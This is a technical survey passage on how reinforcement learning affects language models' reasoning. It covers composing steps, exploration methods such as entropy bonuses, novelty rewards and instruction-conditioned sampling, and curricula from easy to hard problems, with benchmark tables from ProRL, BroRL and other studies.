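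Xu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Composition-RL*, applied this idea to a standard set of competition problems. They joined problems in pairs so that the second needs the answer to the first. For example, the solutions of |2n − 7| = 3 add up to 7. The joined problem calls this sum X, defines Y as 6 less than X, and puts Y in place of a 1 in another problem. The researchers then tested the models on problems with three parts:

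| Model size | After RL on single problems | After RL on joined pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 40.3% | 69.4% |
| 8 billion | 46.4% | 73.7% |
| 14 billion | 70.1% | 80.4% |
| 30 billion | 58.5% | 78.4% |

Accuracy rose at every size, although RL training included no three-part problems. Joining problems also seems to help because the model has to work out a value and then use it. With 12,000 training problems in each condition, the 4-billion-parameter model averaged 30.3% on six ordinary benchmarks after training on joined pairs and 28.1% after training on single problems. It averaged only 24.8% after training on prompts that contained two unrelated problems, and 28.0% after training on joined pairs with the first answer supplied.

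These models could already combine steps to some extent, since they solved 40% to 70% of three-part problems without such training. RL on ordinary problems can also improve performance on combined problems. Xu and colleagues compared a published 1.5-billion-parameter model before and after this kind of RL. It gained 2.3 points on single problems and 6.6 on joined pairs. Greater reliability on each part would account for a gain of at most about 4.6 points on pairs, so RL may also have improved the model's ability to join the parts, though the difference is small.

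### How far one variable explains the disagreement

The table compares the main designs. A dash means that RL never posed a combined problem.

| Experiment | Whole solutions before RL | Length of problems in RL | Did combining improve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues, pairs | About 5%, even with three functions | 2 functions | Yes |
| Abdulsalam and colleagues | Half of the easiest problems, within 64 attempts | Mostly the easiest level | Yes |
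| *Select and Improve*, two-part chains in SFT | SFT included short chains | 3–5 parts | Yes |
| *Select and Improve*, no chains in SFT | SFT included no chains | 3–5 parts | No |
| Qu, Qwen models, no worked compositions | None on test problems, within 64 attempts | 2–4 operations | No |
| Qu, Qwen models, 100 worked compositions | 5% to 6% of attempts | 2–4 operations | Yes |
| Shin and colleagues, no warm-up | None | 5 operations | No |
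| Shin and colleagues, after warm-up | Some | 5 operations | Yes |
| Sun and colleagues | – | 1 skill | Rarely |
| He and colleagues, single operations | – | 1 operation | Little |
| Wang and colleagues | – | 1 operation | Yes |

When RL training included combined problems, the results can be explained by whether the model sometimes solved those problems before RL. The number of steps matters mainly because it changes how often the model solved them. This explains most of the disagreement between *Select and Improve* and Yuan and colleagues. However, some studies measure this success rate better than others, and for *Select and Improve* the presence of short chains in SFT is only a rough substitute for it.

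GRPO cannot learn from groups in which every attempt fails, so the zeros in these experiments show that learning never started, not that RL is bad at teaching composition. The runs that succeeded after starting with very few solved problems, such as Gemma's with six out of 2,000, are more informative.

The last three rows need another explanation, because none of those models practised combinations and only Wang and colleagues' clearly improved at them. The reason is probably that the models made different kinds of errors. Wang and colleagues' models began with almost no success on single operations, so practising those removed the main obstacle. Practising single steps could do little for the others, because He and colleagues' models could already perform the operations in the splitting-and-merging task, and Yuan and colleagues' model failed mostly because it ignored the nesting.

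Knowing every step is not enough. RL can teach a model to combine steps if it sometimes combines them already, and practice on single steps can be enough if those steps are the weak point. None of these experiments shows RL teaching composition to a model that had never seen it in any form. Llama, Qwen and Gemma had surely seen nested expressions in pretraining, and the small networks in Abdulsalam et al. and Shin et al. were trained on chains of steps before RL.

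## Ways to make a model try actions it rarely takes

RL can't reinforce a solution until the model samples one, and in several of the composition experiments it never did. Researchers have tried four ways to get a first success: making the model's choices more random, rewarding unusual attempts, prompting the model to follow a different plan, and giving it part of a solution from elsewhere.

### Why random sampling explores so little

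In robotics, small random changes to an action often explore well because a robot that pushes slightly harder than planned still moves, and may move better. Dilkes, Yazdanpanah and Stein (2026) explain why this fails for text in *Instruction-Conditioned Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Self-Distillation to an Unconditioned Policy*. Most of the tens of thousands of tokens in a vocabulary make no sense at a given position, so a random one usually breaks the sentence. Sampling only likely tokens avoids this but mostly changes the wording. A model that writes "we start by" instead of "first, we" will usually continue with the same plan.

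Random errors also do more damage in long solutions because, as *TRE* (2026) points out, one wrong step often invalidates everything after it. If extra randomness ruins one token in 1,000, a 1,000-token solution has a 37% chance of containing no ruined tokens, and a 5,000-token solution has less than a 1% chance.

Training then removes much of the randomness the model had. The usual measure is the entropy of the next token,

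H = −Σ p log p,

where the sum runs over the vocabulary and p is each token's probability. It is zero when the model is certain. If a token the model already favours has a positive advantage, the update makes the model even more certain. A rare token with a positive advantage has the opposite effect, but the model seldom samples rare tokens. verl's *Recipe* (2025), a documentation page for an open-source training library, reports that accuracy R follows R = −a·e^H + b during training, where a and b are fitted constants. Accuracy would therefore stop rising at b − a, when entropy reaches zero. The formula describes how accuracy rises as entropy falls, but it does not show that adding entropy would raise accuracy.

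Song, Kempe and Munos (2025) found in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* that the loss of variety spreads from solved problems to unsolved ones. They compared how many training questions RL and the base model had each solved at least once in the same number of attempts. RL was ahead early on but eventually fell behind. This should not happen if the model learned each question separately, because GRPO would leave its answers to unsolved questions unchanged. But the model also began giving fewer different answers to the questions it had not solved. Because the same parameters are used for every question, training on one problem can make the model overconfident on others, just as it can teach the model a step that is useful for them.

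### Controlling entropy and temperature

The simplest way is to raise the sampling temperature. According to *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), a high fixed temperature produces more nonsense as well as more variety, while a low one produces repetitive answers. The paper suggests exploring more at the start of a response, where variety helps most.

Another standard method adds average token entropy to the training objective:

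objective = expected reward + β × average H.

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models*, tested an entropy bonus on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Entropy stayed under control when the bonus's weight, β, was 0.001, but at β = 0.005 it had risen out of control by step 40, and the model wrote mostly meaningless text. The bonus formula favors such text. A model that splits its probability equally between two sensible tokens has an entropy of about 0.7, while one that spreads it evenly over 100,000 tokens has an entropy of 11.5 and therefore gets a bonus about 17 times as large.

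The SIREN method measures entropy only among the most likely tokens, and only at the positions where the model is least certain. Words such as "Once" and "Then", which often set the direction of the reasoning, tend to occur at these positions. SIREN also pulls entropy towards its starting value instead of continually increasing it. Across five mathematics benchmarks, average single-attempt accuracy was 44.2% with ordinary RL, 44.5% with the plain entropy bonus and 46.1% with SIREN. With majority voting, SIREN scored 54.6% and ordinary RL 48.7%, but about four fifths of that difference comes from seven AIME problems.

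The methods on verl's page, Clip-Cov and KL-Cov, instead restrict updates on the small share of tokens that causes most of the fall in entropy. KL-Cov raised average accuracy on seven benchmarks from 38.6% to 40.6% for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 45.8% to 52.2% for a 32-billion-parameter model. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy* (2025) proves that, with random rewards, GRPO's ordinary limit on updates from below-average attempts raises entropy, while its limit on updates from above-average attempts lowers it. Developers can therefore control entropy by setting the two limits separately.

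All these methods add little computation, since training already computes the token probabilities. But higher average accuracy doesn't mean a model can solve more problems.

### Six methods compared at 64 attempts

The newest comparison at a large number of attempts is *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (November 2026). Yu, Li and Wu trained two Qwen2.5 models on the same 8,000 problems with six RL methods: GRPO, Clip-Cov, KL-Cov, DAPO, EP-GRPO and GTPO. DAPO replaces groups whose attempts all succeed or all fail, while EP-GRPO and GTPO adjust updates according to the model's uncertainty.

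They also measured the effective number of solution strategies each model kept. This is the exponential of the entropy across strategies in correct, soundly reasoned solutions. Two equally common strategies count as 2, while a 90% to 10% split counts as about 1.4. The table gives pass@64 on MATH500 and the effective number of strategies as a share of the base model's.

| Method | 3B, pass@64 | 3B, strategies kept | 7B, pass@64 | 7B, strategies kept |
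|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 92.8% | 100% | 94.8% | 100% |
| GRPO | 93.0% | 94.2% | 93.0% | 89.6% |
| DAPO | 91.2% | 91.1% | 92.6% | 88.8% |
| Clip-Cov | 93.2% | 96.0% | – | 93.5% |
| KL-Cov | 93.6% | 94.8% | 94.0% | 92.3% |
| EP-GRPO | 93.2% | 99.9% | 94.8% | 96.2% |
| GTPO | 85.6% | 83.7% | 89.6% | 85.9% |

No method beat its base model by more than 0.8 points, or four problems, and every method reduced the variety of strategies. Some reduced it much less than others, and models that kept more strategies tended to have higher pass@64. The benchmark leaves little room for gains because the larger base model failed only about 26 of the 500 problems. Each method also had only one run.

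Total entropy did not predict which method would do best. Failed attempts generally had higher token entropy than successful ones, so a method can preserve entropy by keeping the model uncertain where it fails. Training can also collapse, as it did for the 7B Clip-Cov model, whose entry is missing from the table. Late in training, the share of its responses with a final answer in the required form fell from 95.2% to 1.0%. Once nearly every attempt failed, there was almost no training signal left to help the model recover.

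AIME problems leave more room for improvement. *Rebellious Student* (2026) tested Qwen3-8B-Base on AIME24 and AIME26 with up to 256 attempts, and found that GRPO with an entropy bonus did about as well as plain GRPO across that range. DIVER, a bonus for variety among whole responses, helped slightly, mainly with many attempts. The evidence therefore supports using entropy control to lose fewer existing solutions, but not to find new ones.

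### Rewarding rare answers

A bonus can reward what is unusual about a whole attempt, so the model gains nothing from choosing odd tokens for their own sake. The number of possible responses is far too large to count how often each has occurred, but Song and colleagues found fewer than 50 different final answers per question on average, even after many attempts. They therefore count answers. If the model has given answer a to question x a total of N times, the bonus is proportional to

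min(1, 1/√N).

An answer the model has given once earns 1, and one it has given 100 times earns 0.1.

With this bonus, the model solved more of its training questions, but test results did not improve consistently. Song and colleagues suspect that revisiting wrong answers hurts generalisation. In a game with random outcomes, learning a move's value may take several tries, but a wrong answer to a mathematics problem is wrong every time. Subtracting a constant from the bonus worked better. With a constant of 0.5, the bonus is positive for answers the model has given fewer than four times and negative for answers it has given more than four times. This version generally did better than GRPO on tests, with up to 32 attempts per problem.

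The model could get the bonus by keeping its reasoning and changing only the number at the end. To prevent this, Song and colleagues exclude the final answer from the update, so training changes only the reasoning that leads to it.

Another method penalises an answer for each other attempt in the group that gives the same one. With this penalty, groups of eight attempts at unsolved questions contained 5.4 different answers on average, compared with 4.8 under GRPO. This helps at test time, when several attempts should differ, but a model could avoid the penalty by giving eight different wrong answers and repeating those eight every time the question comes up. Counting matching answers takes almost no compute, but it doesn't work for proofs or long programs, where almost every output is different.

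### Rewarding unfamiliar reasoning

Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, measure novelty inside the network. They average the final hidden states over a response to get a vector h, then add a multiple of

hᵀ Σ⁻¹ h, where Σ = λI + Σⱼ hⱼhⱼᵀ

to the response's reward. The sum runs over all responses in the group, I is the identity matrix, and λ is a small constant. The bonus is large when a response points in a direction that few others share. If seven of eight responses have the same vector of length 1 and the eighth is at right angles to it, each of the seven earns about 0.14 and the eighth about 1.

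Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct trained with this bonus needed 80 attempts on AIME 2024 to match what a GRPO-trained model achieved with 256. When many attempts were allowed, the bonus preserved or improved on the base model's coverage on all three benchmarks, while GRPO lowered it. Responses from the model trained with the bonus were also less likely under the base model than responses from the GRPO-trained model. Tuyls and colleagues read this as a sign that the training went beyond sharpening, but unusual wording would also make responses less likely under the base model.

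Tests of the same measure without training show how it can fail. Each test drew many responses and used the measure to choose a varied subset to check. This usually found a correct answer sooner than random choice, but not when the responses were drawn at a temperature of 1.5, probably because incoherent text also scores as novel. For the weakest models, the measure brought no benefit or made results worse. It therefore requires a model whose hidden states already separate different ideas from nonsense.

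### The novelty bonus on OlymMATH-Hard

One way to avoid rewarding nonsense is to give the bonus only to correct attempts. In *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026) score each correct attempt with a frozen copy of the model from before RL. They average −log p over only the 100 tokens to which the frozen model gives the lowest probability, because an average over all of the roughly 25,000 tokens would barely differ between attempts. They then standardise the score among the correct attempts at the same problem, limit it to between −2 and 2, and add a tenth of it to the reward.

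A 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model was fine-tuned on solutions to logic puzzles and then trained with RL on the same kinds of puzzle. Neither stage included math problems. OlymMATH-Hard contains 100 olympiad-level problems.

| Model | Pass@1 | Pass@32 |
|---|---|---|
| Before puzzle training | 1.5% | 16% |
| After SFT on puzzles | 2.7% | 23% |
| After ordinary RL | 2.8% | 29% |
| After RL with the novelty bonus | 3.2% | 36% |

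These percentages correspond to about 90 correct attempts over 29 problems with ordinary RL and about 102 over 36 problems with the bonus, so the bonus spread a similar number of successes over more problems.

Maniparambil and colleagues attribute the gain to habits that the bonus preserved. They trained a classifier to label passages of reasoning, and found that ordinary RL reduced tentative guesses from 2.0 to 0.6 per attempt and backtracking from 0.41 to 0.08. With the bonus, backtracking returned to its level before RL, and guessing recovered to about 60% of its earlier level. But only three of the 24 correct attempts at problems that the bonus model alone solved contained the recovery patterns they looked for, so these habits can directly account for only a small part of the gain.

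The gain is uncertain. The bonus model solved 16 problems that the ordinary RL model did not, but failed on nine that the ordinary model solved. If the two models were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 23% of the time. The bonus model must have solved most of those 16 problems only once or twice each, and 32 attempts are too few to show that the ordinary model can't solve them. Still, the result fits the idea that a bonus can protect solution methods that ordinary RL would make rarer.

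The bonus requires an extra pass of the frozen model over each attempt, but the RL runs with and without it took about the same time, roughly 70 hours on eight GPUs. The bonus can lower accuracy on the training tasks. The model trained with it solved 46% of one type of puzzle on the first attempt, compared with 79.5% for the model trained without it, but did better on another type.

### Switching strategy before the model starts writing

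A bonus can reward a rare attempt only after the model has made it, and making the model's probabilities more even doesn't guarantee that it will sample a useful alternative. *Nudging Beyond the Comfort Zone* (2026) therefore argues for changing the prompt.

Cui, Long and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Knows Another Way*, looked for alternative strategies that a model already had by grouping its solutions according to their internal representations. They found seven candidates. For five of these, a short written instruction reliably led the model to use the strategy, while a placebo instruction of the same length did not. Without instructions, the model mostly kept to one strategy on each problem. When that strategy failed, switching to the best alternative solved more problems than making the same number of extra attempts in the usual way. The researchers chose the best alternative in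 hindsight, so the result shows how much switching could help if one knew in advance which strategy to pick.

Their training method, PSRA, has to make that choice before it's known which prompts will work. The model first attempts each problem twice with the plain prompt and twice with each of the five instructions. PSRA then allocates an average of ten more attempts per problem to the prompts most likely to give both successes and failures. Suppose the initial estimate of an instruction's success rate is 10%, and both trial attempts fail. The estimated chance that six more attempts would include a success is then 26%. PSRA trains the model on the instructed attempts as if they were responses to the plain prompt, so the model doesn't need the instructions afterwards. An additional training term keeps it responsive to the instructions during training.

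The PSRA model solved 26% of the problems that the base model had failed 16 times in a row, compared with 17% for GRPO and 19% for a version with randomly chosen instructions. The base model may have failed some of these problems by chance, but that affects all three figures alike, so the nine-point lead over GRPO is more informative than the figures themselves. The lead also generally grew as the number of attempts rose to 128. PSRA uses 22 attempts per problem on average, and Cui and colleagues gave the other methods the same number. These results suggest that PSRA makes more problems solvable within a given number of attempts, using strategies the model already had.

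### Exploring with instructions, then removing them

Dilkes and colleagues use a simpler scheme, Instruction-Conditioned Exploration (ICE). In each group of eight attempts, five have a different instruction added to the prompt, such as to look for symmetry in the problem, and three have only the plain prompt. Training maximises

reward − β × KL(correct instructed attempts ‖ plain model).

The last term takes the correct solutions the model wrote with the instruction and trains it to write them without the instruction. Excluding the incorrect ones is essential, because accuracy fell 12.9% below that of ordinary DAPO when Dilkes and colleagues included them.

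For Qwen3-1.7B, ICE raised average accuracy on five benchmarks from 24.4% to 25.6%. The table shows a separate test on 120 contest problems.

| Qwen3-1.7B | Pass@1, plain prompt | Pass@256, plain prompt | Pass@256, with instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 8.0% | 51.2% | 54.4% |
| After DAPO | 10.4% | 48.3% | – |
| After ICE | 11.8% | 47.5% | 50.8% |

The instructions increased the untrained model's coverage, but training did not carry that increase over to the plain prompt. After ICE, the model solved fewer problems within 256 attempts than before training, even with the instructions. The differences are only a few problems, so they don't show that ICE is worse than DAPO, but there is no evidence here that ICE expands what the model can solve.

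For Qwen3-4B, the instructions lowered the base model's coverage from 63.3% to 55.8%, and ICE did not improve accuracy. Researchers can therefore check whether a set of instructions is likely to help by testing the base model with and without them, which takes little compute. ICE requires one extra pass through the model per update and no extra attempts.

*Guided-RLVR* (2026) learns which words to encourage at the start of a sentence when the model is uncertain. *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR* (2026) trains a separate network to explore and passes along only selected attempts.

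### Solutions and hints from outside

If the model almost never samples a necessary step, solutions from another source can supply it. LUFFY, the method in *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance* (2025), adds solutions from a stronger model, such as DeepSeek-R1, to GRPO's groups. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) reproduces LUFFY with one outside solution and seven of the model's own attempts per group. The outside solution gets a large positive advantage if all seven attempts fail, because it is the group's only success, but if all seven succeed, every advantage is zero and the model doesn't imitate the outside solution.

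A further change makes the model learn more from unfamiliar tokens. Without it, the update for each token in the outside solution is proportional to u, the probability the model gives that token, so the steps the model most needs to learn would have the least effect. LUFFY replaces u with

u / (u + 0.1),

as *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey updated since, explains. At u = 0.001, this makes the update about ten times as large. At u = 0.9, it makes it about a tenth as large.

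On six mathematics benchmarks, ordinary RL averaged 45.5% and the full LUFFY method 50.1%. Adding outside solutions without the other changes gave 44.4%, and reweighting the model's own attempts in the same way, without outside solutions, gave 42.0%. The gain therefore depended on both the outside solutions and a way to learn from their unlikely parts. Cui and colleagues compared methods at equal budgets with another model and training set. LUFFY averaged 35.0%, GRPO 34.6% and PSRA 36.9%, so the advantage of outside solutions varies a lot with the setting.

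A partial solution reveals less. In the earlier example of a twenty-step solution, a model that gets each step right half the time completes it about once in a million attempts. If the model receives the first 15 steps, it completes the remaining five once in 32 attempts, and 22% of groups of eight attempts contain a success. BREAD starts attempts from parts of an expert's solution, while HINT gives only abstract advice. In the same comparison, BREAD averaged 34.9% and HINT averaged 35.7%. Gradually shortening the part of the solution that the model receives would create a curriculum.

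Training on solutions from a stronger model or a person can help a model solve problems it couldn't solve by sampling on its own, because those solutions contain steps it would almost never write. Yue and colleagues saw this when they trained a model only on a stronger model's solutions. This doesn't show that RL can discover such steps, since the stronger model or person had already found them. The method also requires a source that can solve the problem, and no such source exists for an open problem.

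The more outside help reveals about a solution, the less of that solution counts as the model's own discovery. Advice to look for symmetry leaves nearly all the work to the model, but if the model is given the first 15 of 20 steps, those may include the only difficult one. Even ICE used some outside help, since two Claude models proposed its candidate instructions, and it then used the Qwen model's own results to choose which to keep.

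## Building up from short or easy problems to hard ones

A model given the first 15 steps of a 20-step solution is practising on a five-step problem. If five-step problems of the same kind are available, the model can practise on those instead, without seeing part of an answer. The aim of such a curriculum is for the model to solve the harder problems often enough for RL to work on them.

### Coverage of blocks instead of whole solutions

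*Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* (Rajaraman, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proves that a curriculum can greatly reduce the coverage RL needs. In the paper's setting, a machine reads a string of T symbols and changes its state after each one. The model sees the starting state and the string, and must predict the final state without knowing the machine's rule. A simple example is adding numbers on a clock face, where each symbol is a number to add and the state is the total so far.

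The base model is competent only on blocks of B steps, where B is much smaller than T. A checker tests whether a guessed final state is right. The opening part of a long problem is a shorter problem, so the same checker can test the state at the end of any block.

Suppose a problem consists of ten blocks and the base model gets each one right half the time. Direct sampling then solves the problem once in 1,024 attempts on average, which takes about 10,000 blocks. AutoLearn.RL, the algorithm of Rajaraman and colleagues, instead samples the first block until its end state passes the check, then does the same for each later block, starting from the state that the previous block reached. This takes two tries per block on average, or 20 blocks in all.

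Up to this point, the saving is the one that step-by-step checking gives, with blocks in place of steps, and the model has learned nothing. But the algorithm now has ten short problems with known answers, all governed by the same rule, and the base model already solves half of them on the first try. RL can therefore train the model on blocks. Afterwards, the model can join blocks into whole solutions without the checker:

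| Each block right | Ten blocks, one attempt | Forty blocks, one attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (base model) | 0.1% | about 1 in a trillion |
| 90% | 35% | 1.5% |
| 97.5% | 78% | 36% |
| 99.5% | 95% | 82% |

Longer problems need more reliable blocks, and training one model to very high reliability takes many examples. AutoLearn.RL reduces the number of examples needed by boosting, which trains a series of mediocre models and takes their majority vote. If 13 models each got 25% of blocks wrong, and their mistakes were independent, the majority would be wrong on only 2.4% of blocks. Real models tend to make the same mistakes, so the algorithm trains each new model mainly on blocks that the earlier ones got wrong.

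Leaving out logarithmic factors, the number of questions to the checker is at most about

d/ε + (T/B) × d × C_ans + d × C_seq

where ε is the error allowed at the end and d measures how complex the possible rules are. C_ans is the number of tries the base model needs to get a block's end state right, and C_seq is the number it needs to get every state in the block right. The two can differ because a model may reach the right end state through wrong intermediate ones. Direct RL needs about d × C/ε questions, where C is the number of tries for a whole solution and can be as large as C_seq multiplied by itself T/B times. With the curriculum, the number of blocks only multiplies the cost. Rajaraman and colleagues call this coverage expansion.

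The proof assumes the Markov property, meaning that the current state contains everything from the past that matters for the future. It also assumes that the same state and symbol always lead to the same next state, wherever they occur in the string. Without these assumptions, a block cut from the middle of a problem would not be a problem in its own right. The trained model must also use only the current state, though a "state" may be a whole chunk of text. The theorem therefore does not cover an ordinary transformer, which can use everything it has written.

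How much the curriculum saves depends on the hardest block, just as step-by-step checking depends on the hardest step. If the base model gets one of the blocks right only once in 1,024 tries, C_ans is 1,024 and the curriculum saves almost nothing.

### Giving a language model the current state

A language model normally chooses its next action based on everything it has written so far, so the same position can come with quite different inputs depending on how the model reached it. For example, a Sudoku puzzle with ten empty cells can be filled in correctly in 3,628,800 orders, but these pass through only 1,024 different boards. A model given the order of moves has to learn that many histories are equivalent. If it is given only the current board, what it learns on one path applies directly to every other path through that board.

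*Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States* (Yuan and Xie, 2026) first compares two kinds of input to a small network, using a combination lock with ten positions. At each position, one of two moves takes the agent forward and the other sends it back to the start. A network that received the agent's current position learned the combination within 30,000 training steps, while a network that received the agent's past actions had still not reached the goal after 800,000.

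They then trained two Qwen models with GRPO on three puzzles: Sudoku, Sokoban (pushing boxes onto marked squares) and Futoshiki (filling a grid so that no number repeats in a row or column and all inequality signs hold). After brief SFT, each model chose one move at a time and earned a reward only for solving the whole puzzle. The table shows Qwen3-4B's results before and after RL, with 128 attempts per puzzle.

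| What the model sees | Sokoban, pass@1 | Sokoban, pass@128 | Futoshiki, pass@1 | Futoshiki, pass@128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting board and past moves | 0.2% → 2.3% | 22% → 4% | 0.0% → 0.1% | 5% → 7% |
| All past boards and moves | 1.4% → 57.4% | 61% → 67% | 0.3% → 44.4% | 20% → 55% |
| Current board only | 0.4% → 76.1% | 28% → 81% | 0.1% → 75.0% | 11% → 85% |

The Futoshiki model in the last row began with a success rate close to the 1 in 1,024 of the running example, and RL raised it to 75%. The same model was also tested on Futoshiki puzzles harder than any in training. Before RL it solved none of them within 128 attempts, and afterwards 42.6% of single attempts succeeded. This gain must come from what the model learned on easier puzzles. The model had little room to improve on Sudoku, where pass@128 fell slightly, from 100% to 98%.

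On Sokoban, the smaller Qwen2.5-3B solved 0.5% of attempts before RL when it saw past moves and 0.2% when it saw the current board. After RL, it solved 1.0% with past moves and 89.7% with the board, so the models that saw the board did not simply have a better start. Yuan and Xie also trained models by telling them how good each move really was, which largely removes the problem of working out which moves deserve credit. With this training, on an easier set of Sokoban puzzles, Qwen2.5-3B still solved only 0.2% with past moves, against 94.2% with the current board. As they argue, the remaining difference is probably in how well the models generalise.

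The comparison puts ordinary language models at a disadvantage, because Yuan and Xie did not let any of the models reason before moving. When they allowed reasoning, the model often worked out future boards in its own text, which gave it the state that the experiment was meant to control. The results therefore show that a model needs the state in some form, but not that RL on normal reasoning models fails because they lack it. The baseline was also the model after SFT on bare moves, and the original Qwen3-4B might solve many of these puzzles if it could reason at length.

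Puzzles also have an obvious state. During training, the real game supplied each new board, and at test time a separate model predicted it. Yuan and Xie prove that errors in these predictions reduce performance by at most an amount proportional to the cube of the number of moves, which is much better than exponential growth but could still matter in long tasks. They suggest using the lemmas proved so far as the state for mathematics, and the current code with its error messages for programming. But a list of proved lemmas would leave out failed attempts, which may also contain useful information.

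### A long plateau and a sudden rise

Partial credit can play the same role as easier problems. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao et al., 2025) tested this with DELTA, a collection of programming tasks generated in families. The most useful tasks come from Manufactoria, an old browser game about factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. The researchers invented a text language for building the factories and wrote new puzzles, so no model could have seen either in pretraining.

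In the HAS family of puzzles, a factory must accept exactly those robots whose tape contains a given pattern, such as green, green, red, blue, blue. Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of the 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts each. Its average success rate was therefore almost certainly below 1 in 4,000. GRPO with a reward for complete solutions did not improve the model, because every attempt in every group failed.

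The researchers next rewarded the share of test cases that each program passed. The reward rose for about 100 steps and levelled off, with complete solutions still far below 1% of attempts. They then switched back to rewarding only complete solutions. The model showed little visible progress for about 450 more steps, then its success rate rose abruptly to nearly 100%, and the trained model solved all the test puzzles. Sun and colleagues call this grokking, a term for sudden generalisation after a long period without visible progress.

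The model probably produced some complete solutions during the plateau. Each step used 768 rollouts, so 450 steps used about 346,000. At a success rate of 1 in 10,000, about 35 of those would be complete solutions. In the key-and-hammer games of Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues, runs had an even chance with about that many successful groups. The setups differ, but in both, one method solves the whole family.

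This is one of the clearest cases of RL solving problems that the base model practically never solved. The test puzzles were not in the training set, and the change is far too large to be sampling noise. Sun and colleagues saw the same pattern with Nemotron-14B, a larger model from another developer, and with Qwen on two other families. Some of the gain may come from learning to write an unfamiliar language without errors rather than from learning a new strategy, and the success rate does not show how much. Partial credit also gave the model outside information, because the test cases showed which failed programs were closer to working.

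On PREPEND, another Manufactoria family, partial credit rose a little and levelled off, and the model never produced a complete solution during training. Passing more tests does not always bring a program closer to a solution. For example, a factory that rejects every robot passes all the tests in which rejection is correct, but improving on it may require a completely different design.

Sun and colleagues also tried to shorten the plateau. When they added up to three earlier successes to a problem's new group of attempts, the plateau ended sooner, but the model then took longer to reach its final level. Showing the model which tests it had failed and letting it continue also ended the plateau sooner, but made training less stable. Training can also run too long, as on one family of problems where success collapsed some time after the model had mastered it.

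### Prolonged training on many kinds of problem

In DELTA, a person decided when to change the reward. A long run on problems of mixed difficulty can produce a curriculum automatically if it skips problems that the model always solves or always fails. As the model improves, problems that it used to fail every time become ones it sometimes solves, and they enter training. ProRL, the 1.5-billion-parameter model that Wu and colleagues tested, comes from NVIDIA's attempt to keep such a run going for thousands of steps.

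*Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025), by a team that overlaps with ProRL's, describes the method and its results. The team started from a model that DeepSeek had already trained on solutions from its larger R1, and used about 16,000 GPU-hours. To keep the model exploring, they sampled at a high temperature and let the probability of rare tokens rise faster than usual. They also penalised drift from a reference copy of the model, but replaced that copy with the current model whenever progress stalled, so the penalty did not keep the model close to its starting point for the whole run.

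| Type of task | Training problems | Reward | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 40,000 | Complete solutions only | 14.7% |
| Programming | 24,000 | Share of tests passed | 13.9% |
| Science | 25,000 | Complete solutions only | 25.1% |
| Logic puzzles | 37,000 | Partial credit | 54.8% |
| Following instructions | 10,000 | Partial credit | 18.1% |

The gain on logic puzzles is the largest but the hardest to interpret. The starting model did badly even on simple arithmetic puzzles because it put its answers in a box, as in mathematics problems, instead of between the required tags. RL corrected this quickly. On several harder groups of puzzles, including games, the model often made little real progress. *Scaling Up RL* attributes this to missing reasoning skills or background knowledge, and suggests that more fine-tuning data may be needed before RL can help.

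These gains are in average scores and don't show whether prolonged RL makes new problems solvable. Yue and colleagues left open whether a model trained for much longer would overtake its base model at large k. Wu and colleagues, some of whom also worked on ProRL, ran the best test so far. With thousands of attempts per question, the first version of ProRL solved 36 questions that its base model did not and failed 163 that the base model solved. The second version, trained for longer, gained 48 and lost 175, 12 more of each.

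The results vary a lot between puzzles. In a hard graph-colouring task, ProRL solved 96% of questions on the first attempt and its base model 12%, but both solved all of them within 2,048 attempts. In a task that involved counting the legs of a group of animals, ProRL led by 28% to 4% on the first attempt, but the base model led by 40% to 30% at 1,024 attempts. ProRL kept its lead at the largest number of attempts on only three of the tasks that Wu and colleagues plotted. One of these was BoxNet, where ProRL appeared to find solutions the base model could already produce, but about 32 times as often. Only nine of the 48 newly solved questions were in mathematics. Prolonged training clearly made ProRL more reliable, but the evidence that it enabled the model to solve new problems is limited to a few kinds of puzzle.

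The main follow-up, also from NVIDIA, is *BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025). It continued training the second version after 3,000 steps, when progress had stalled, and compared the usual 16 rollouts per problem with 512. More rollouts make an update less likely to miss a rare solution and accidentally lower its probability. A solution with a 1 in 1,024 chance per rollout has a 1.6% chance of appearing at least once in 16 rollouts and a 39% chance in 512.

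| Continued training | Hours | Mathematics | Programming | Logic puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 61.7 | 52.0 | 61.3 |
| 16 rollouts per problem | 134 | 62.0 | 52.7 | 61.5 |
| 512 rollouts per problem | 123 | 62.9 | 53.5 | 62.8 |
| 512 rollouts per problem | 174 | 63.0 | 54.2 | 63.1 |

The model kept improving with 512 rollouts, so the stall was at least partly due to the training method. But no score rose by much more than two points, and on a few benchmarks neither method helped consistently. Liu and colleagues measured first-attempt success, so the experiment does not show whether the wider sampling recovered any of the lost questions. Researchers outside NVIDIA do not seem to have repeated the full ProRL run.

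### When building up fails

A curriculum needs easier problems that involve what the hard one requires. AutoLearn.RL can cut short problems out of long ones because any stretch of the machine's computation is itself a valid problem. A proof that depends on one unusual construction may not divide this way, because any problem that teaches the construction may be just as hard. Suqin Yuan and colleagues trained only on problems where every attempt had failed. This requires no easier problems, but it can only steer the model away from wrong answers it has already given.

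Easier problems must also use the same steps as the hard ones. Sun and colleagues tested this on HAS by replacing partial credit with a sequence of easier puzzle families. After training on the same basic puzzles, one model practised recognising repeated colour patterns, while another practised reading the colours as a binary number and comparing it with a threshold. These two intermediate families were about equally difficult, and each had around 550 training puzzles. The first model then mastered HAS almost completely, while the second model's success rate stayed low. Zhang and colleagues recommend training on problems at the edge of a model's competence, but difficulty alone would not have distinguished these two families.

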